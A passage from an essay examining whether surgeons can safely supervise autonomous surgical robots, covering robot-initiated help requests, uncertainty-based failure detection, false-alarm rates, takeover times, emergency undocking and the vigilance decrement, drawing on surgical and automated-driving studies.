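Defenders also argue that patients can be safer even if supervision gets worse. With one faulty stitch in 500, a robot makes 20 faults in 10,000 stitches, and a surgeon who repairs 66% of them lets about 7 through. If the robot becomes ten times as reliable and the surgeon so out of practice that they repair none, only 2 get through. The argument holds only if the remaining faults are no more harmful than the earlier ones, which is doubtful if engineers have removed the easy faults first. Relying on the robot in this way also changes what a hospital can honestly tell patients, because their safety would then depend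 on the robot's reliability and not on the surgeon beside it.

Bainbridge proposed using an alarm to detect rare faults, since operators' attention is limited. She saw that part of the problem would remain, because someone must notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator is unlikely to check an alarm that has worked properly for months.

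## The case for robots that ask for help and monitor the surgeon

An alarm like the one Bainbridge proposed would relieve the surgeon of some of the watching. Some engineers want to go further and build robots that help with supervision. Such a robot would estimate when it is likely to fail and request help, or track the surgeon's attention or workload and adjust its own work to match. *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (2024) identifies knowing when the robot lacks confidence and should hand over as the most immediate concern in giving surgical robots more autonomy.

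### Who decides when the surgeon steps in

Roboticists distinguish human-gated control, in which a person watches the robot and decides when to intervene, from robot-gated control, in which the robot requests the intervention. If a robot is about to make a stitch too shallow, a human-gated system depends on the surgeon to notice in time, while a robot-gated system would ideally stop before the needle goes in and call the surgeon.

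Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that human-gated control demands continuous monitoring and that people are unreliable judges of when a robot needs them. Some evidence from outside surgery supports this. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices were as confident as experts about their interventions but performed worse than experienced participants, and in some scenarios worse than the robot did alone. Only 19 people rated their confidence, seven of them novices, but the result still matters for surgery because even expert surgeons would at first be novices at supervising a robot.

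In a robot-gated system, one common trigger for requesting help is novelty, meaning that the situation looks unlike anything in the robot's training. Hoque and colleagues in Goldberg's laboratory think novelty is not enough, because some familiar steps leave little room for error, such as bringing a fork close to a person's mouth. Placing a clip on the cystic duct is probably another. The group's system therefore also estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position, and requests help if the situation is too unfamiliar or that chance is too low.

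In a test of the system, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next-best algorithm, the people did 58% better at their own task and the robots 80% better at theirs. But users decide how often they are willing to be interrupted, and the software sets its thresholds to match. Other robot-gated methods also need someone to tune them for each task or choose an intervention rate, as *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) points out. A fixed limit on interruptions makes sense for a warehouse, but a surgeon who set one would be accepting any failures that happened because the limit kept the robot from asking for help.

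### A robot that predicts its own failures

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, built a robot-gated system on a research version of the da Vinci. The robot holds a piece of chicken or beef and has to move it until the tissue takes on a target shape. Surgeons do something similar when they fold tissue back to see what lies beneath. The system works in five steps:

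1. A depth camera records the tissue's current shape as a cloud of points. The software also receives the target shape and the point where the robot grips the tissue.
2. Five neural networks each propose a movement. They all trained on the same 11,566 simulated manipulations of a box-shaped object, but each started from different random settings.
3. The software averages the five proposals to get the robot's movement and measures how much they disagree. If p₁ to p₅ are the proposed changes in position and p̄ is their average, the disagreement is (‖p₁ − p̄‖² + … + ‖p₅ − p̄‖²) / 5. It does the same for rotation, using angles.
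4. After the robot's first movement, the networks make new proposals, and the software calculates how much their disagreement has changed.
5. If the disagreement has not fallen far enough, the robot requests help and a person teleoperates the rest of the task. Otherwise the robot carries on.

The fourth step was essential because the amount of disagreement hardly differed between successful and failed trials, while the change in disagreement after the first movement separated them well. Perhaps the networks' outputs can differ at the start because several movements would work, and converge only if the first movement was a good choice.

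Thompson and colleagues set the thresholds using 30 trials on chicken, then tested them unchanged in 20 more trials on chicken and 20 on beef. The robot failed in 21 of these 40 trials when working alone. In the table, a request is needless if the robot would have succeeded in that trial by itself.

| Signal that triggers a request | Failures caught, of 21 | Needless requests, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
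| Position | 19 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 |
| Either | 20 | 9 |

With the position signal, the combined failure rate of the robot and person fell from 52.5% to 5%. Thompson and colleagues also report that the robot could still work autonomously in about 79% of trials, but that figure covers only the 19 trials in which it needed no help. Across all 40 trials, the robot worked without asking for help in 17, and it failed in two of those.

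The thresholds transferred unevenly to a new task. In ten trials where a person controlled one arm and the robot the other, the position signal produced seven requests for help, only one of them necessary. The rotation signal, which had performed worse earlier, produced only the necessary request. A hospital would probably have to recalibrate such a system for each subtask.

The person who took over completed the task every time, but the circumstances were easy. The request came after a single movement, the tissue was not bleeding, and nothing suggests that they had to hurry. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can predict some of its failures early, but weak evidence about how well a surgeon would rescue a task that has already gone wrong.

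### How many of the requests would be real

In the position-signal trials, 19 of the 23 requests were necessary. That proportion is high because the robot failed about half the time. A robot reliable enough for patients would fail far less often, and most of its requests would then be false alarms.

Suppose a robot fails in one of every 100 subtasks, and its detector catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of successful subtasks. In 10,000 subtasks, the detector catches 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 successes. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

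With the detection rates that Thompson and colleagues measured for the position signal, only about 4% of alarms would be real at this failure rate. Making the robot more reliable worsens the problem. If it failed once in 1,000 subtasks, about 2% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be real. At the original failure rate, raising that detector's detection rate from 90% to 99% would bring the share of real alarms only to 17%, while reducing its rate of false flags from 5% to 0.5% would bring it to 65%.

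A surgeon who finds that more than five in six alarms are false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may check it less carefully. The surgeon also has little reason to keep watching between alarms, because only about one in 940 subtasks without an alarm contains a failure, even though ten failures in the 10,000 subtasks produce no alarm.

Patient monitors in hospitals already sound too many needless alarms. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of studies in intensive care, as many as 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and the overload can lead nurses to respond late or not at all. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* adds that staff may silence or disable alarms. In operating rooms, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* counted 11.7 alarms per patient. Clinicians silenced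 or acknowledged only 19% of them, though some of the others may have stopped by themselves.

A surgeon can't ignore a robot's request for help in quite the same way, because the robot stops when it asks. In the example, it would stop during about one in 17 subtasks. If the surgeon does the subtask by hand, even a false alarm provides some practice. But a surgeon who expects a false alarm may return control to the robot after a quick glance.

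That could cancel the benefit of the alarm. In the earlier illustration, an alarm that independently catches 90% of errors would raise the share of errors the surgeon notices from 90% to 99%, and the share repaired from 66% to 72%. But if false alarms made the surgeon dismiss more real errors, and the rate of correct judgements fell from 90% to below about 82%, the surgeon would repair fewer errors than with no alarm.

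Thompson and colleagues try to minimise the number of missed failures plus the number of needless requests, with each needless request weighted by the chance that it causes a failure elsewhere, for instance by distracting the surgeon from another patient. In their 40 trials, adding the rotation signal to the position signal caught one more failure but produced five more needless requests. This is worthwhile if fewer than one in five needless requests causes a failure. For a robot that fails once in 100 subtasks, the same change would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 550 did. The best threshold for a laboratory robot could therefore be far too sensitive for a reliable one.

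### When the robot is confident and wrong

The main objection to relying on requests is that a robot may be confident and wrong, and so not ask for help. Five networks trained on the same examples can have the same gaps and produce the same bad movement. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that learned models tend to underestimate their uncertainty in unfamiliar situations, which is when a surgeon most needs the warning.

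Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, adapted the method of Thompson and colleagues to robots doing four other tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, and tested it on 320 failed and 80 successful runs. It caught 32% of the failures, with false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs. It caught none of the failures in which a needle or ring slipped, or in which the camera froze. A frozen camera gives every network the same outdated picture, so the freeze does not make them disagree. The poor result does not contradict the earlier one, because the adapted version used three networks instead of five and a different control method. But it suggests that disagreement between networks reveals only some kinds of failure.

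One response is to monitor what happens to the tissue and instruments, regardless of how confident the robot is. Huang and colleagues' detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given movement, and raises an alarm when the real image differs too much from the predicted one. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of failures, again with a 2.5% false alarm rate, and took about a second on average to react. If one subtask in 100 failed, about 28% of its alarms would be real.

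The same detector caught only 46% of the failures, however, when the camera was fixed further away, and an operation may not allow a camera so close to the instrument's tip. The experiments also used synthetic tissue and one operator's demonstrations. A more basic limit is that the detector is designed to detect abnormal events, and a clip that closes neatly on the wrong tube might look like a successful one.

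Another reply is to limit the harm a robot can do when nobody has detected the failure. Empleo and colleagues trained a robot to insert a needle in a surgical simulator, and used disagreement between networks to decide when to return control to the surgeon. They also added a separate layer of software, called a control barrier function, which changes any command that would take the instrument outside a permitted region. This layer still works if the uncertainty check fails, and in the simulator it prevented movements such as pulling the needle out in a way that would tear the wound. It could also stay active while the surgeon operates by hand. But people have to set the boundaries, so the layer protects patients only from errors that someone foresaw. A boundary near an artery is also useful only as long as the software has the artery's position right.

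A third reply is to accept part of the objection. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) proposes, for supervised robots in general, that designers sort tasks by whether the robot can usefully measure its own confidence. The robot asks for help on tasks where it can. On the others, the system relies on the person's situation awareness, which the designers try to support with a better display. A surgeon would no longer have to watch for the errors the robot can predict, but would still have to watch for those that come without warning.

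### Robots that respond to the surgeon

If the surgeon has to keep watching, the robot could check that they are. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, built a robotic bone drill that gives less help when the user looks away. The user wears an eye-tracking headset and pushes the drill forward through a handheld device. The software calculates the percentage of the last two seconds that the user spent looking at the vertebra, the drill or its planned path. If it is above 90%, the robot drives the drill by itself at 1 mm per second. If it is below 10%, the robot gives no help, so the drill advances only if the user pushes. Between these limits, the robot's share of the work rises in proportion to the percentage.

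Three participants, whom Chen and colleagues do not describe as surgeons, each drilled a 30 mm hole in synthetic bone under full robot control, full human control and the attention-based system. During each run, they spent 20 seconds doing mental arithmetic on another screen. Under full robot control, the drill could advance up to 20 mm, two thirds of the hole, while the participant was looking at the other screen. Chen and colleagues report that the drill moved least during the distraction under the attention-based system, which also required the least physical effort over the whole task.

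The study had three participants and no tests of statistical significance, so it shows only that the idea can work. The distraction was also easy to detect, because it drew the participants' eyes to another screen. Someone who stares at the drill while thinking about the next patient would count as fully attentive.

A robot can also give more help when the surgeon is under strain. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the robot clears blood from the surgeon's view when software detects a high mental workload from brain activity and eye movements.

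Their first study tested how well software could detect high workload. Eight participants moved pegs with normal and then reversed controls, and the software could tell the easy condition from the hard one with up to 78% accuracy, using 170 seconds of brain signals alone. Ten students then did a needle-passing task on a simulator, with and without simulated bleeding. Adding eye tracking gave an accuracy of about 80% and reduced the data needed to as little as 25 seconds, which is still slow for a sudden bleed. The software could also have learned to recognise reactions to blood rather than workload, since bleeding defined the high-workload condition.

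In the second study, students controlled the suction themselves in some trials of the needle task, and in others the robot started it when it detected high workload. (The paper gives the number of students as eight in one place and ten in another.) With the robot's help, they took 334 seconds on average instead of 486 and rated their workload lower, but the workload index measured from their brain signals and eye movements did not differ significantly. The study did not test a robot that removed blood whenever it detected any, so the students may have been faster because they no longer had to switch between instruments, and using the brain signals may not have helped.

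These two systems could start helping a surgeon with one task at the same moment as they stop helping with another. When bleeding draws a surgeon's attention from the drill, it would make sense for the drill to stop and the suction to start, because drilling can pause without harm and suction needs less supervision. Stopping would be riskier when the robot is halfway through closing a clip on an artery, so designers would have to decide for each subtask what the robot should do when the surgeon's attention lapses.

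Requiring the surgeon to direct each action is a simpler way to keep them involved. Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs (2017), in *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks*, tried to match the way people communicate with a robot to how closely they supervise it. When the robot had the least autonomy, users controlled each small movement from a keyboard. When it had more, they guided its path with hand-motion devices or used spoken commands to start whole actions. When it had the most, it worked alone. Ten engineering students each tried two of the five interfaces on two training tasks, making a straight incision and moving three rings between pegs.

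The computer-controlled robot was the most accurate at the incision. It was also the fastest at the ring task, at 61 seconds, but dropped 0.70 rings per trial. With spoken commands, the task took 77 seconds and the robot dropped 0.20 rings per trial. More human control was not always better, since students using one hand-tracking device took 360 seconds and dropped 1.30. Spoken commands could only start whole actions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of speaking from the benefit of supervising one action at a time. The results suggest that a surgeon could prevent some mistakes by directing a robot this way, though they would then have less attention for the rest of the operation.

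## Can a surgeon take over in time?

Whether the surgeon or the robot detects a problem first, the surgeon needs time to take over. Suppose a robot is sewing a wound and its needle starts to drift toward a blood vessel. The surgeon has to notice the drift, decide to intervene, and re-engage the controls, which at a console means looking into the display, taking hold of the handles and connecting them to the instruments. Their first movements may then be clumsy, so they also need time to regain precise control.

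A stop button changes which of these stages are urgent. If the surgeon presses it as soon as they decide to intervene, the needle halts before they touch the handles, so they don't have to rush to re-engage the controls. But if the needle has already punctured a vessel, there can be a second deadline for controlling the bleeding.

### Distance divided by speed

The time available for stopping the robot depends on how far the instrument is from the structure at risk and how fast it is moving:

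time available = distance to the structure at risk ÷ tool speed

If the needle is 5 mm from the vessel and moving toward it at 5 mm per second, the surgeon has one second to notice, decide and press the button. At 1 mm per second, they would have five seconds. If the needle started 20 mm away and moved at the original speed, they would have four.

*Integrated Planning and Control of Robotic Surgical Instruments for Tasks Autonomy* (2023) describes a robot that sewed artificial and pig tissue with a top speed of 16 mm per second. At that speed, it would cover 5 mm in about a third of a second.

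| Tool speed | 5 mm away | 10 mm away | 20 mm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| 5 mm per second | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| 16 mm per second | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |

The instrument also travels a little further after the surgeon presses stop. Ge, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARTS*, measured this on a three-armed research robot by pressing the supervisor's stop button ten times at each of several speeds. The instrument travelled another 0.72 mm on average when moving at 10 mm per second, 1.46 mm at 20 and 7.76 mm at 100. If the instrument is 5 mm from the vessel and moving at 10 mm per second, the extra travel cuts the time the surgeon has to press the button from 0.5 to 0.43 seconds. At 100 mm per second, the instrument would hit the vessel even if the surgeon pressed the button immediately.

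After stopping, the arms held their position to within 0.014 mm. The button does not switch off the robot's electrosurgical generator, which supplies the current for cutting and sealing tissue. The generator has its own power switch, so a supervisor might need to stop two machines.

To stop an error, the surgeon has only the distance that remains once the error becomes visible. This can be much shorter than the distance that remained when the robot went astray, especially if tissue hides the needle. Some subtasks involve hardly any distance at all. If a robot closes a clip on the wrong tube, the surgeon has only the time the jaws take to close.

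Slowing the robot down gives the surgeon more time to react, but it also means the surgeon has to watch for longer. Designers could limit the added time by slowing the robot only near vulnerable structures. For example, reducing its speed from 5 to 1 mm per second over the last 10 mm would add eight seconds to each approach. A larger safety margin adds no time, but the anatomy often leaves no room for one.

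### A takeover experiment at a surgical console

The closest experiment to a timed takeover at a surgical console had people drive a simulated car. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) connected a da Vinci console to a driving simulator, using its hand controls as a steering wheel and its pedals as an accelerator and brake. The console suited the experiment because users can see the display only with their head inside the console, and a sensor detects whether their head is there.

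Fifteen licensed drivers, aged 21 to 34, each completed four runs after a minute of practice. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant kept their head out of the console and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the participant had to take over. In two runs, the pedestrian had stepped into the road. In the other two, the alarm was false and the pedestrian was walking along the pavement. Participants knew they would be penalised for braking unnecessarily, so they had to judge the situation as well as react.

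Participants took 2.82 seconds on average to steer or brake in runs that ended in a collision, and 2.70 seconds in runs that did not. In both cases, they had used most of the three-second warning. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that reacting sooner prevented collisions. Most collisions were with the curb, which suggests that some participants reacted in time but steered badly.

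After each run, the participants answered questions about the scene, such as what had caused the emergency, what the speed limit was and what colour trousers the pedestrian wore. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. They averaged 3.87 points after runs without a collision and 2.79 after runs with one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). When the researchers analysed the four runs separately, participants with higher scores had fewer collisions in the third and fourth runs (p = 0.019 and 0.033).

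Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation is crucial to a successful takeover. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Neither result has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold under a standard correction for testing four runs separately. The participants also answered the questions afterwards, so a collision may have affected what they remembered. Still, the answers show how little people can know about a situation they have just taken charge of. After the last false alarm, only 60% identified the automated system as the cause of the emergency.

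The participants' awareness scores improved over the four runs, but their takeover times did not, and experienced drivers were no faster than others. The experiment had no comparison group that watched the road throughout, so it can't show how much texting slowed people down. A surgeon who is watching the needle might react much faster. But an alarm signaled when the drivers had to act, and a surgeon may have to notice the fault without one.

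*Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, by Nagy, Drexler and colleagues, describes a 2020 pilot with seven people that used a similar set-up with eight runs, half of them in simulated heavy rain. They defined takeover time as the time from the alarm to the first large turn of the wheel or use of the brake. A driver who jerks the wheel and hits the curb has completed the takeover under this definition, because it leaves out the last stage, regaining precise control.

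In the pilot, the car switched to manual control as soon as the alarm sounded, and it was already drifting out of its lane by the time the participants looked into the display. A surgical robot, by contrast, can usually stop and hold its position while the surgeon gets ready. This makes the surgeon's task easier than the driver's, unless the patient is bleeding.

### Why the average takeover time is not enough

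Takeover times vary widely between people and situations. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment with 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, who were sometimes also doing a distracting second task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. The researchers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, advise designers to allow for this whole range instead of the average.

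It would be hard to follow this advice in surgery just by increasing the safety margin. At 5 mm per second, an instrument travels 14 mm in 2.8 seconds, roughly the average in the console experiment, and about 13 cm in 25.7 seconds. A surgeon can't keep a needle 13 cm away from every blood vessel. The slowest drivers had no reason to hurry, so 25.7 seconds is a poor guide to how quickly people react in an emergency. But a margin based on a surgeon's average time would be too small in roughly half of takeovers.

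Drivers may also need time to adjust after they have taken the wheel. R&D World's *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016) reports that taking back control affected how 22 drivers steered in a test-track experiment at Stanford University. Surgeons could have a similar problem because consoles scale down their hand movements. On the robot that Ge and colleagues built, the instrument moves a quarter as far as the hand. A surgeon who has not touched the handles for 15 minutes might misjudge the scaling at first, and even a small error near an artery could injure the patient.

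### Delays in the machine and delays in the person

Some of the delay in a takeover comes from the machine. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested a new console in a live pig. A veterinarian with 18 minutes of practice used it to teleoperate part of a gallbladder removal. The veterinarian connected or disconnected the hand controls with a pedal 101 times, and the command took effect within 0.2 seconds every time. While the controls were connected, the instrument's tip lagged about 230 milliseconds behind its commanded position. Ge and colleagues measured a lag of 58 milliseconds between the handle and the robot's arm.

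Lags of this length probably matter less than those in long-distance surgery. In *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery* (2009), four people did a test task with different artificial delays. They took about a minute with a delay of 100 milliseconds, much the same as with no delay once they had practised. They took 66 to 80 seconds at 300 milliseconds, depending on the session, and 99 to 157 seconds at 700 milliseconds.

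People can take much longer than the machine to re-engage the controls. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, timed an experienced operator taking over an industrial robot that tightens bolts. Over 20 trials, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to controlling it by hand, not counting the time taken to notice the problem and decide to act. In one trial the recovery failed because the robot's arm collided with itself.

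After a successful takeover, the surgeon may still need time to fix the problem. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of teleoperated bolting at the JET fusion facility, where individual problems caused delays of 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes, mostly because of small misalignments.

Some of the apparent human delay comes from the design of the controls. Before taking over the bolting robot, the operator had to line up the handle with the tool, and Pagliara and colleagues expect that automatic alignment would save time. Similarly, Ge and colleagues' surgical robot reconnects an arm only when the handle's angle is within 10° of the instrument's, because otherwise the instrument could jump.

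Connecting too quickly also has risks. In bench tests of their console, Kim and colleagues found that the instrument moved 1.1 to 3.3 mm immediately after reconnection, because the operator's hand was already moving when they pressed the pedal. This movement could use up more than half of a 5 mm margin. A surgeon in a hurry seems especially likely to make this mistake.

Deciding whether to intervene can also take a long time, even for experienced people. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels, which got into difficulty at set points. Novices stepped in earliest, while people with more experience gave the robot longer to free itself. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes got free in that time. The most experienced group had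 only five members, so the result is tentative.

Waiting made sense in the tunnels because a stuck robot did no damage, but in surgery the same habit could be dangerous. Thompson and colleagues point out that a supervisor deciding when to step in has to predict what the robot will do next. A surgeon who has often seen a robot recover from its own mistakes has good reason to expect it to recover again. With only a second to act, it would be safer to stop the robot first and decide afterwards, unless it has half closed a clip on an artery. Surgeons are more likely to stop first if a needless stop delays them by only a few seconds.

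### When the robot itself fails

Sometimes the surgeon can't take over through the console because the robot has broken down. During the pig experiment, the patient-side robot stalled for 3.7 minutes and the team had to restart its software. The console kept sending commands, but the instruments' recorded positions did not change. If a restart fails or the patient can't wait, the team has to detach the robot from the patient (undocking) and finish with another technique, such as open surgery.

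*When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) reviews how surgical teams prepare for such emergencies with teleoperated robots. Some failures involve a single instrument, such as a needle driver that sticks or breaks, or scissors that lose a tip. A fragment can stay in the patient unnoticed until a scan after the operation. Other failures affect the whole system, such as recurring errors, a malfunctioning arm, or a lost connection between the console and the robot. The review gives no figures for how often these failures happen or how often teams have to convert, so it can't show how likely a supervising surgeon is to face one.

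One hospital's procedure starts with the words "Emergency undock", which only the surgeon at the console or the lead anaesthetist may say. Everyone in the room then has a fixed task. The team practised with the real robot and a mannequin, and reduced its undocking time from 3 minutes to 40 seconds. In another hospital, drills made undocking considerably faster but did not change how knowledgeable or confident staff said they felt. A team's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it can undock.

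Conversion takes longer than undocking because the surgeon still has to reach the patient and open the body, or set up instruments for keyhole surgery. Büdeyri and colleagues describe a programme that trains teams for emergency conversion from robotic to open chest surgery. The teams used checklists and rehearsed announcing the emergency, stopping the robot and opening the chest. Afterwards they missed fewer steps and timed them better. These results come from simulations, so they don't show whether the training helps patients in real emergencies.

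Forty seconds is far too long to stop a needle that is 5 mm from a vessel, but it may be quick enough to treat some bleeding. Teams that work with autonomous robots would also need to rehearse checking the robot's finished stitches or clips, a step that the teleoperation drills leave out. The surgeon would then continue by hand, with whatever manual skill they have kept.

### What nobody has timed in surgery

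No published experiment appears to have timed surgeons as they take over a surgical task from an autonomous robot. Researchers usually measure how well the robot works. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) lists task completion time as one of the most common measures. The studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed report results such as completion time, workload and users' confidence. One found that surgeon and robot coordinated effectively when they handed over to each other, but that doesn't show how long an emergency takeover would take.

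Some studies of surgical robots count interventions. Hari and colleagues recorded how many stitches their robot completed between requests for help. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a surgeon with 27 years of experience never had to correct the autonomous camera by hand, while one with 5 years did so four times. These counts can't show whether a surgeon would react quickly enough in the second before a needle reaches a vessel.

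Adding the drivers' 2.8 seconds to the bolting operator's 3 to 10 would not give a sound estimate of a surgeon's takeover time. The driving figure already includes time to reach for the controls, and the bolting figure includes time to line up a handle, which a surgeon may not need to do before pressing stop. The drivers were also looking at their phones, and the bolting operator knew the robot had stopped. A surgeon could be faster than these figures suggest if watching closely, or slower if they have to interpret a subtle change in bleeding tissue.

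A useful experiment would have experienced surgeons watch a robot that occasionally makes a mistake without warning. It would measure the time from the first visible sign of the mistake until the robot stops, and until the surgeon has made a sound repair. It would also have to count the mistakes that nobody noticed. These have no takeover time, so an average could make supervision look fast even if the surgeons missed half of the mistakes.

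## Does attention last through a long operation?

A surgeon may fail to notice a robot's mistake because they have been operating for hours, slept badly, or spent too long watching a machine that hardly ever fails. These causes have different remedies, though people tend to call all of them fatigue.

Operating is tiring because it combines awkward postures, fine control and long concentration, and a console adds some strain. *A System for Surgeon Fatigue Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2025), from Wayne State University, notes that surgeons have to rely heavily on their eyes because the robot gives them little sense of touch, and that they keep having to adjust the camera. This kind of tiredness builds up with work and eases with rest. A surgeon who has lost sleep is already impaired before the operation starts, and a few minutes' rest won't make up for a night on call. The vigilance decrement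 can affect even a well-rested person whose only task is to watch for something rare.

A robot that sews by itself spares the surgeon's hands and back, so it should reduce tiredness from operating. But the surgeon then has to spend more time watching, and attention tends to decline during long periods of watching (the vigilance decrement). The robot also doesn't make up for lost sleep, and a sleepy surgeon may find it harder to stay alert while watching than while sewing.

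### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could work before they began to miss targets. He built a test in which people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and they had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

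The task was easy, but people missed more of the skips as time went on. They did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback on their performance. In later experiments of this type, most of the decline usually came within the first 20 to 30 minutes. Much of the decline may therefore happen before Bainbridge's half-hour limit is reached.

Attention can decline even with more complicated displays. In the late 1970s, researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration had 52 people watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen always showed 16 targets, and ten times in each half hour the characters beside one of them changed. People took longer to detect the changes as the session went on.

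Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think watching is so undemanding that people get bored and their minds wander. Others think it is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can recover it. Surgeons who are bored need more to do, but if they are overloaded, they need an easier display or a rest. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, report evidence for both causes in simulated driving, so a remedy for one could make the other worse.

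### Forty minutes in a simulated car

Driving researchers have tested something closer to the supervising surgeon's job. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people sit in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. The participants watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections, a hazard the automation could not detect, and pressed a button when they saw one. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also tended to react more slowly, and they described the task as difficult and stressful.

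The same researchers then ran a larger experiment with 60 licensed drivers (Rice University, 2019). The simulated car travelled at 60 mph through fog, and a stopped vehicle came into view every two or four seconds, depending on the group. Each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 was dangerous because its front end stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane. The vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road for half of the drivers and appeared on a random side for the rest.

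Drivers' accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, they detected at best about 88% of the hazards. Those who had more vehicles to check, or could not predict which side a hazard would be on, did worse overall. This supports the view that watching is hard work and not merely dull.

The drivers detected fewer dangerous vehicles in the second ten-minute period than in the first, with no clear change after that. They also raised fewer false alarms over time, so the drop in detection may partly reflect a growing reluctance to press the button. Dangerous vehicles had been about twice as common in the practice drive, which could have made the drivers too ready to press it at first. But a separate analysis found that they also became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones, which reluctance alone would not explain.

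These two experiments didn't compare automated driving with manual driving, so they can't show that automation caused the decline. A later simulator experiment by Greenlee's group did compare them. According to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), people in that experiment became worse at distinguishing hazards over time when the car drove itself, but their performance did not change when they drove manually.

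A surgeon would face errors far less often than these drivers did. In the experiment with 60 people, a dangerous vehicle appeared every 38 to 75 seconds on average. If a robot made one faulty stitch in 500 and took 159 seconds per stitch, as STITCH did when working alone, the surgeon would watch about 22 hours of stitching between faults. Experimenters need frequent hazards to collect enough data, but someone who expects a hazard every minute has more reason to keep looking than someone who has not seen one for weeks.

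### Results from real roads

The evidence from real cars is less clear. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, both manually and with the car controlling its own speed and steering. The drivers responded to a detection task throughout, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined more steeply when the automation was on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and Biondi and colleagues attribute the variation between cars to differences in displays and controls.

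A more reassuring study of the same four models, *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), found no meaningful differences in alertness or workload between manual and automated driving. The small differences suggested that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road when the automation was on. The researchers tested 71 drivers in drives of about 20 minutes on two interstate highways in Utah, one quiet and winding and the other busier and fairly straight. A small motor on the driver's arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch as quickly as possible. The researchers also recorded brain activity and heart rate.

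These results don't necessarily conflict, because performance can decline faster in one condition while the averages stay similar. But the two groups interpreted slow responses differently. Biondi and colleagues took increasing slowness as a sign of fading vigilance. Strayer and colleagues took slower responses under automation as a sign that the road was occupying more of the driver's attention, partly because the brain recordings suggested this too. They acknowledge that the vibration test alone can't distinguish a drowsy driver from a busy one. It also doesn't measure whether drivers notice hazards. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the studies may not be fully independent.

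The drivers in Utah were new to these cars and had a researcher in the passenger seat, either of which could have kept them alert. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, left the researcher out of the car and gave people more time to get used to the technology. Participants drove partially automated cars to work for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded them. Once a week, they had to drive without the automation to give a fair comparison.

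The recordings showed no significant increase in fatigue or fidgeting when drivers used the automation. Drivers tended to switch it on when the road was undemanding, so they were already at risk of getting tired. Without the weekly comparison, the automation could have seemed to cause tiredness that came from the road. The cars' warnings, which often mean that a driver has let go of the wheel or looked away, did become more frequent over the weeks. Drivers can also miss hazards without yawning or fidgeting, so a lack of visible fatigue doesn't show that they were watching the road well.

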